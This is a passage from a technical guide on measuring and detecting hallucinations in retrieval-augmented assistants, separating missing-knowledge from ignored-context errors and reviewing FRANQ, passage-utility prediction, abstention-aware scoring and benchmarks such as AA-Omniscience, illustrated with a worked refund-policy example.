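| Errors flagged | 69 | 55 |
| Corrected with one pooled sensitivity of 0.775 | 89 | 71 |

The pooled correction makes Model 2 look clearly better, although both models make the same number of errors. Dividing the flags for each error type by the judge's sensitivity to that type (57 ÷ 0.95 and 12 ÷ 0.60 for Model 1) recovers the true counts. The hand-labelled sample therefore needs enough cases of each type to estimate these sensitivities, including omissions, which a judge that checks only for support will never flag.

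The judge can also detect an error but mislabel its type. If it labels 10% of missing-knowledge errors as ignored context, a model with 200 missing-knowledge errors will appear to have 20 ignored-context errors even if it has none. People should record the true type of every error in the sample, so that the evaluator can count how often the judge gives each label to each type and correct the rates together.

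## Calibrating and reporting each error separately

Once people have recorded the true type of each error, an evaluator can measure how well a detector finds each type. Suppose a detector's AUROC is 0.85 on missing-knowledge errors but only 0.50 on ignored-context errors. Its cut-off for blocking an answer catches 80% of the missing-knowledge errors and 10% of the ignored-context errors. Two teams each test it on 200 errors and the same set of correct answers:

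| Team | Missing-knowledge errors | Ignored-context errors | Pooled AUROC | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 150 | 50 | 0.76 | 125 of 200 (62.5%) |
| Team 2 | 50 | 150 | 0.59 | 55 of 200 (27.5%) |

Team 1 would probably keep the detector and Team 2 would probably drop it, although it works in exactly the same way for both.

A pooled score can also fall when the product improves. Suppose Team 1 improves its search software, which cuts its missing-knowledge errors from 150 to 50 and leaves its 50 ignored-context errors unchanged. The pooled AUROC falls from 0.76 to 0.68, and the share of errors caught falls from 62.5% to 45%, but the detector now misses 55 wrong answers, down from 75.

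### Combining support with uncertainty

A support score, such as an entailment classifier's, can catch the confident "30 days" answer that semantic entropy misses. How to combine the two scores depends on whether answers must match the policy or the facts. If they must match the policy, the software can block any answer that contradicts it, however confident the model is, and use uncertainty mainly when the policy doesn't settle the question. If they must match the facts, an answer that the policy doesn't support may still be right, so the software needs another way to estimate whether it is.

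FRANQ is a method for the case where truth has the final say. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, split an answer into claims and estimate the probability that each is true:

P(true) = s × P(true if supported) + (1 − s) × P(true if unsupported)

Here s is the probability that the retrieved passages support the claim, as estimated by the entailment classifier AlignScore. For long answers, the method estimates the truth of a supported claim by the probability of its tokens given the question and the passages. If the passages don't support the claim, the method treats it as coming from the model's memory, so it removes the passages and has the model score the same tokens again. For short answers, it uses semantic entropy for supported claims and EigV, the approximate count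 of distinct meanings, for unsupported ones.

These scores are on different scales, so FRANQ's main version calibrates them with isotonic regression. This method uses claims that people or software have labelled true or false to fit a step function that never decreases and that converts a raw score into roughly the share of claims with similar scores that were true. FRANQ fits one function to supported claims and another to unsupported ones, because at the same raw score, 95% of claims might be true in one group and 70% in the other.

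### What FRANQ's tests measured

For long answers, Fadeeva and colleagues used 76 questions: the 44 hardest from RAGTruth and 32 technical questions written by GPT-4. The models received three Wikipedia passages per question. GPT-4o with web search labelled each claim for truth and for support, and people rechecked every claim it had labelled false or unverifiable. On the claims from Llama 3B, this recheck raised label accuracy from 78% to 91%. For short answers, the team used 1,000 test questions from each of four standard sets.

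The table shows prediction-rejection ratios for the main version of FRANQ and the best non-FRANQ method. The ratios are calculated over rejection rates of up to 50% of the answers.

| Model | Long answers, FRANQ | Long answers, best other | Short answers, FRANQ | Short answers, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Llama 8B | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Falcon 3B | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
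| Gemma (4B for long answers, 12B for short) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

FRANQ led on three of the four models in both tests, but mostly by small margins. Each comparison is against the best of about ten other methods, picked after the test, which makes FRANQ's lead look smaller than it would against any one method chosen in advance. But the long-answer results are imprecise because only about 6% of the claims were false, or roughly 70 of Llama 3B's test claims. A variant that ignored support when calibrating was the best method for Gemma's long answers and among the worst for Llama 8B's.

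Separate results for each component are more informative than the combined score. On Llama 3B's long answers, AlignScore had an AUROC of 0.86 for detecting unsupported claims, but only 0.48, about chance, for detecting which of those unsupported claims were false. The probability without the passages had an AUROC of 0.67 on that second task. A support score therefore doesn't replace an estimate of truth, and evaluators should test each component on its own task.

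These experiments provide little evidence about ignored context. For long answers, Fadeeva and colleagues prompted the models to take half their claims from the passages and half from their own knowledge, so unsupported claims were often what they had asked for. They also merged the claims that contradicted the passages, fewer than 5% of the total, with claims that didn't appear in the passages.

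FRANQ can also rank a wrong answer above a right one when the model has a strong but outdated memory. This table applies the uncalibrated formula for long answers to Firm A, whose policy gives 14 days:

| Answer | Support | Probability with policy | Probability without policy | FRANQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "30 days" | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| "14 days" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.86 |

The formula counts the model's confident memory as evidence that "30 days" is true. Calibration could correct this, but only if the labelled examples include enough answers that contradict their documents. Firm A would do better to block answers with low support.

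Support has the opposite weakness when the documents are wrong. In another test, Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4o insert plausible errors into half of the retrieved passages. AlignScore's prediction-rejection ratio fell to −0.03, slightly worse than rejecting answers at random, while the probability computed without the passages scored 0.41. FRANQ scored 0.48, but for this test the researchers changed it to estimate the truth of supported claims from the model's memory. An operator would have to know that its documents were unreliable to make the same change.

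### Predicting errors from the retrieved passages

A different approach predicts whether the retrieved passages will lead the model to a correct answer. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, give the model a question with one passage at a time and calculate that passage's utility:

utility = (correctness + support) ÷ 2

Correctness is 1 or 0, and support is an entailment classifier's score between 0 and 1. For a question about Firm A's refund period, the utilities might be:

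| Passage and answer | Correctness | Support | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy, model answers 14 days | 1 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Delivery page, model recalls 14 days | 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Old help page, model answers 30 days | 0 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Current policy, model answers 30 days from memory | 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

They then train a small language model to predict utility from the question and passage alone. When the assistant receives five passages, they use the highest predicted utility as its confidence. This takes five runs of the small model, whereas semantic entropy takes ten extra answers from the large model and up to 45 comparisons between them.

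The predictor doesn't take the model's answer as input, so "14 days" and "30 days" get the same score if the question and passages are the same. It could still help detect ignored context by learning which kinds of question the model tends to answer from memory. But it can't catch an occasional error on a question the model usually gets right. Taking the highest utility score among the passages also hides conflicts, because if a current policy scores highest, the result is the same whether or not an old help page was retrieved with it.

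Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata tested 400 questions per set. These are the AUROCs for Gemma2-9B, with one column for predictors trained on the same question set and another for a predictor trained only on SQuAD:

| Questions | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Utility, same set | Utility, trained on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
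| WebQuestions | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| SQuAD | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.79 | – |
| PopQA | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| RefuNQ | 0.59 | 0.62 | – | 0.81 |

Passage utility did best on most datasets, but P(True) beat it on TriviaQA for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.88 to 0.78. RefuNQ includes questions about things that don't exist, and the researchers counted refusals as incorrect answers, so part of the 0.81 may come from recognizing unanswerable questions rather than predicting invented answers.

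Both methods need labelled examples, but they suit different products. FRANQ assesses the claims in a finished answer, and its version for long answers needs token probabilities. Passage utility works with a model that provides only text, but Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata tested it only on short answers. Neither study reports a separate result for answers that contradict a sufficient document, so an evaluator who wants to measure ignored context has to run that test.

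### Setting thresholds for each error

When an answer arrives, the software doesn't know which error it contains, if any, so it can't pick a threshold by error type directly. It can estimate whether the documents are sufficient, for example with an automatic sufficiency rater, and choose the check accordingly. If the documents are sufficient, the main risk is ignored context and the software applies a threshold to the support score. If they are insufficient or missing, the main risk is missing knowledge and it applies a threshold to the uncertainty estimate. An evaluator can set up these checks in four steps:

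1. **Split the data into three sets.** Use a development set to choose the scores and their settings, a calibration set to choose the thresholds, and a test set to measure the result once. Split by firm, so that two questions about the same refund policy don't end up in different sets.
2. **Choose each threshold on the errors it has to catch.** The uncertainty threshold needs missing-knowledge errors, and the support threshold needs ignored-context errors from counterfactual documents. A simple rule is to let each check block at most 5% of correct answers and see how many errors it catches.
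3. **Put a confidence interval on each result.** If a check catches 120 of 150 missing-knowledge errors, the 95% interval for the share caught is 73% to 86%. If it catches 5 of 50 ignored-context errors, the interval is 4% to 21%. For an AUROC, the evaluator can redraw the firms at random with replacement a thousand times, recompute the AUROC each time, and report the middle 95% of the values.
4. **Recalibrate when the system changes.** A new model changes the probabilities, a new retriever changes which documents are sufficient, and new questions change the mix of errors.

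The second step can also use a single number as its target. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), for example, chooses its abstention threshold on a held-out validation set to maximize an F1 score, which balances the accuracy of attempted answers against coverage. This is reasonable if an unanswered question does about as much harm as a wrong answer, but giving a customer the wrong refund period may do more harm than giving no answer.

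The sufficiency rater will send some answers to the wrong check, so the final test should run the whole system, including the rater, and not just each check on perfectly sorted answers.

The passage-utility results show why recalibration matters. A predictor trained on SQuAD had an AUROC of 0.57 on WebQuestions, compared with 0.70 for one trained on WebQuestions, yet its performance didn't suffer on TriviaQA. An evaluator couldn't have known in advance that it would do worse on one dataset but not the other. Recalibrating needn't take much labelling, since FRANQ's performance levelled off at about 120 labelled short answers or 300 labelled claims from long ones.

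If only the mix of errors changes, and each type is as easy to detect as before, the evaluator can reweight the old results. Reweighting the 80% and 10% gives the 27.5% for Team 2. Calibrated probabilities still need adjusting. For example, if a score means a 10% chance of error when 5% of all answers are wrong, the same score means about a 19% chance when 10% are wrong.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

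A threshold makes a model abstain more often, which would lower its score on most benchmarks. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while abstaining scores 0, so guessing is the better policy however unsure the model is. This also holds for a model with retrieval, because guessing still scores better on average than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful.

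They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, and for t = 0.9 it is 9. For t = 0.75 the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2. An evaluator can run the same questions at several values of t and check whether the model abstains more, and makes fewer errors, as t rises.

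The mathematics shows what the scoring rewards. Kalai and colleagues also claim that this scoring explains why hallucinations survive the later stages of training. Whether it does depends on how much developers train for such tests. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. The review shows that the incentive to guess is common but doesn't measure its effect on training.

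*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same scoring in four other benchmarks and describes one direct way it can enter training. Developers sometimes use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as a source of rewards, and "I don't know" then earns the same zero as a wrong number. The paper also notes that the argument is strongest for multiple-choice tests, where a random guess has a fair chance of being right. A random guess at an open question will almost never be right, so the reward for guessing depends on the model having some idea of the answer.

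The proposed scoring suits missing-knowledge errors better than ignored-context errors, because abstaining is an error when the document has enough information to answer. A confidence target also won't stop a model from answering "30 days" if it is 97% sure, because that answer passes every target below 97%.

### How AA-Omniscience counts hallucinations

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) penalizes wrong answers on 6,000 closed-book questions covering 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The prompt includes an instruction to answer only if confident. A grading model labels each reply correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, "25" is partly correct if the reference answer is 24.8.

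The benchmark has two main measures besides accuracy:

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (partly correct + incorrect + not attempted)

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that the model got right. It therefore measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't produce the right one, and not how often its answers are wrong. The difference is large. This table uses the accuracy and hallucination rates that Jackson and colleagues published in November 2025 to work out the other two columns, the last of which leaves out partly correct answers:

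| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share wrong among right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49 | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39 | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22 | 58% |

Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate of the three because it often declined to answer. But the answers it did give were about as likely to be wrong as GPT-5's. An operator who wants to know how often the model guesses when it lacks a fact needs the published rate, while a customer who has just received an answer would care more about the last column.

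The leading models have improved a great deal since launch, when the best index was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus. In earlier 2026 results from Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33. After GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed it first with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Fable had the highest accuracy, at 67%. If the index still uses the published formula, Fable got about 24% of the questions wrong, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 73%.

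The lowest hallucination rate in the same results was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. Such a small model is unlikely to know many of these facts, so it probably declined nearly all the questions it couldn't answer. Declining those questions is good behaviour, but the rate doesn't measure how many questions the model can answer. Artificial Analysis also has a version 1.1 of the benchmark, so anyone comparing scores should check that they come from the same version.

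A model that declined every question would score 0 on the index, which would have placed it fourth of 36 models at launch. Because the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, answering also raises a model's expected score whenever it is more than 50% sure. A model that answers only when it is 90% sure would follow the prompt and still score lower than one that answers whenever it is 51% sure.

Since every question is closed-book, none of these scores measures ignored context.

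### Closed-book and document tests in developers' reports

Google DeepMind's FACTS suite, published in December 2025, tests closed-book questions and document-based answers separately. Two other parts cover questions that need web search and questions about images. In the document-based part, a reply fails if it doesn't address the user's request, even if the document supports every sentence.

The suite's headline score averages the four parts, which brings back the problem of pooling. A model with 80% on the closed-book part and 60% on the document part gets the same average as one with those scores reversed, if their other results match. The operator of a refund assistant should prefer the model with 80% on documents, but needs the separate scores to identify it.

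OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, published with the model, reports factual error rates separately with web browsing on and off. The model relies on its memory when browsing is off, but an error with browsing on could mean that it never found the right page or that it misused a page it had found. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of browsing but doesn't isolate ignored context.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives separate figures for accuracy, wrong answers and abstentions on AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test, because a single index can hide whether a model makes too many confident errors or abstains too much. The developers used about 3% of the reinforcement-learning mixture to reward the model for answering factual questions when it knew the answer and abstaining when it didn't. Readers can use the three figures to check whether this training removed wrong answers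 or only made the model answer less often.

### A reporting table

A report on a refund assistant can list these results separately in one table. In the example below, the error counts with real and altered policies come from the earlier test of 1,000 firms, in which the model knew the refund periods of 550 firms but not of the other 450. The other counts are invented. Each detector uses a threshold that blocks 5% of correct answers, and we assume the evaluator has already corrected the rates for judge error.

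The rates in these rows have different denominators, so adding or averaging them would be misleading. To predict how many errors customers will see, the operator multiplies each rate by the expected number of questions of that kind. If 2,000 questions next month concern policies that have changed since the model's training, the operator can expect about 240 outdated answers at a 12% error rate. A support check that catches 60 of every 66 such errors would stop about 218 of them.

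| Error type | Denominator | Rate (95% interval) | Detector performance | Remedy the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge: guesses when the policy lacks the answer | 450 questions the model can't answer closed-book, with the deciding passage removed | 150 errors, 33% (29–38%) | Semantic entropy: AUROC 0.85, catches 120 of 150 | Retrieve the missing policy, and abstain when entropy is high |
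| Ignored context: keeps a remembered answer | 550 questions the model can answer closed-book, with the policy altered | 66 errors, 12% (10–15%) | Semantic entropy: AUROC 0.50, catches 7 of 66. Support check: catches 60 of 66 | Block answers that the policy contradicts, and don't rely on entropy |
| Ignored context: wrong answer despite a sufficient policy | 450 questions the model can't answer closed-book, with the real policy | 90 errors, 20% (17–24%) | Semantic entropy: catches 30 of 90. Support check: catches 81 of 90 | Use the support check, and test whether a shorter context reduces misreading |
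| Ignored context: abstains despite a sufficient policy | All 1,000 questions, with the real policy | 10 errors, 1.0% (0.5–1.8%) | Neither score applies, because the reply makes no claim | Revise the prompt if it encourages needless refusals |
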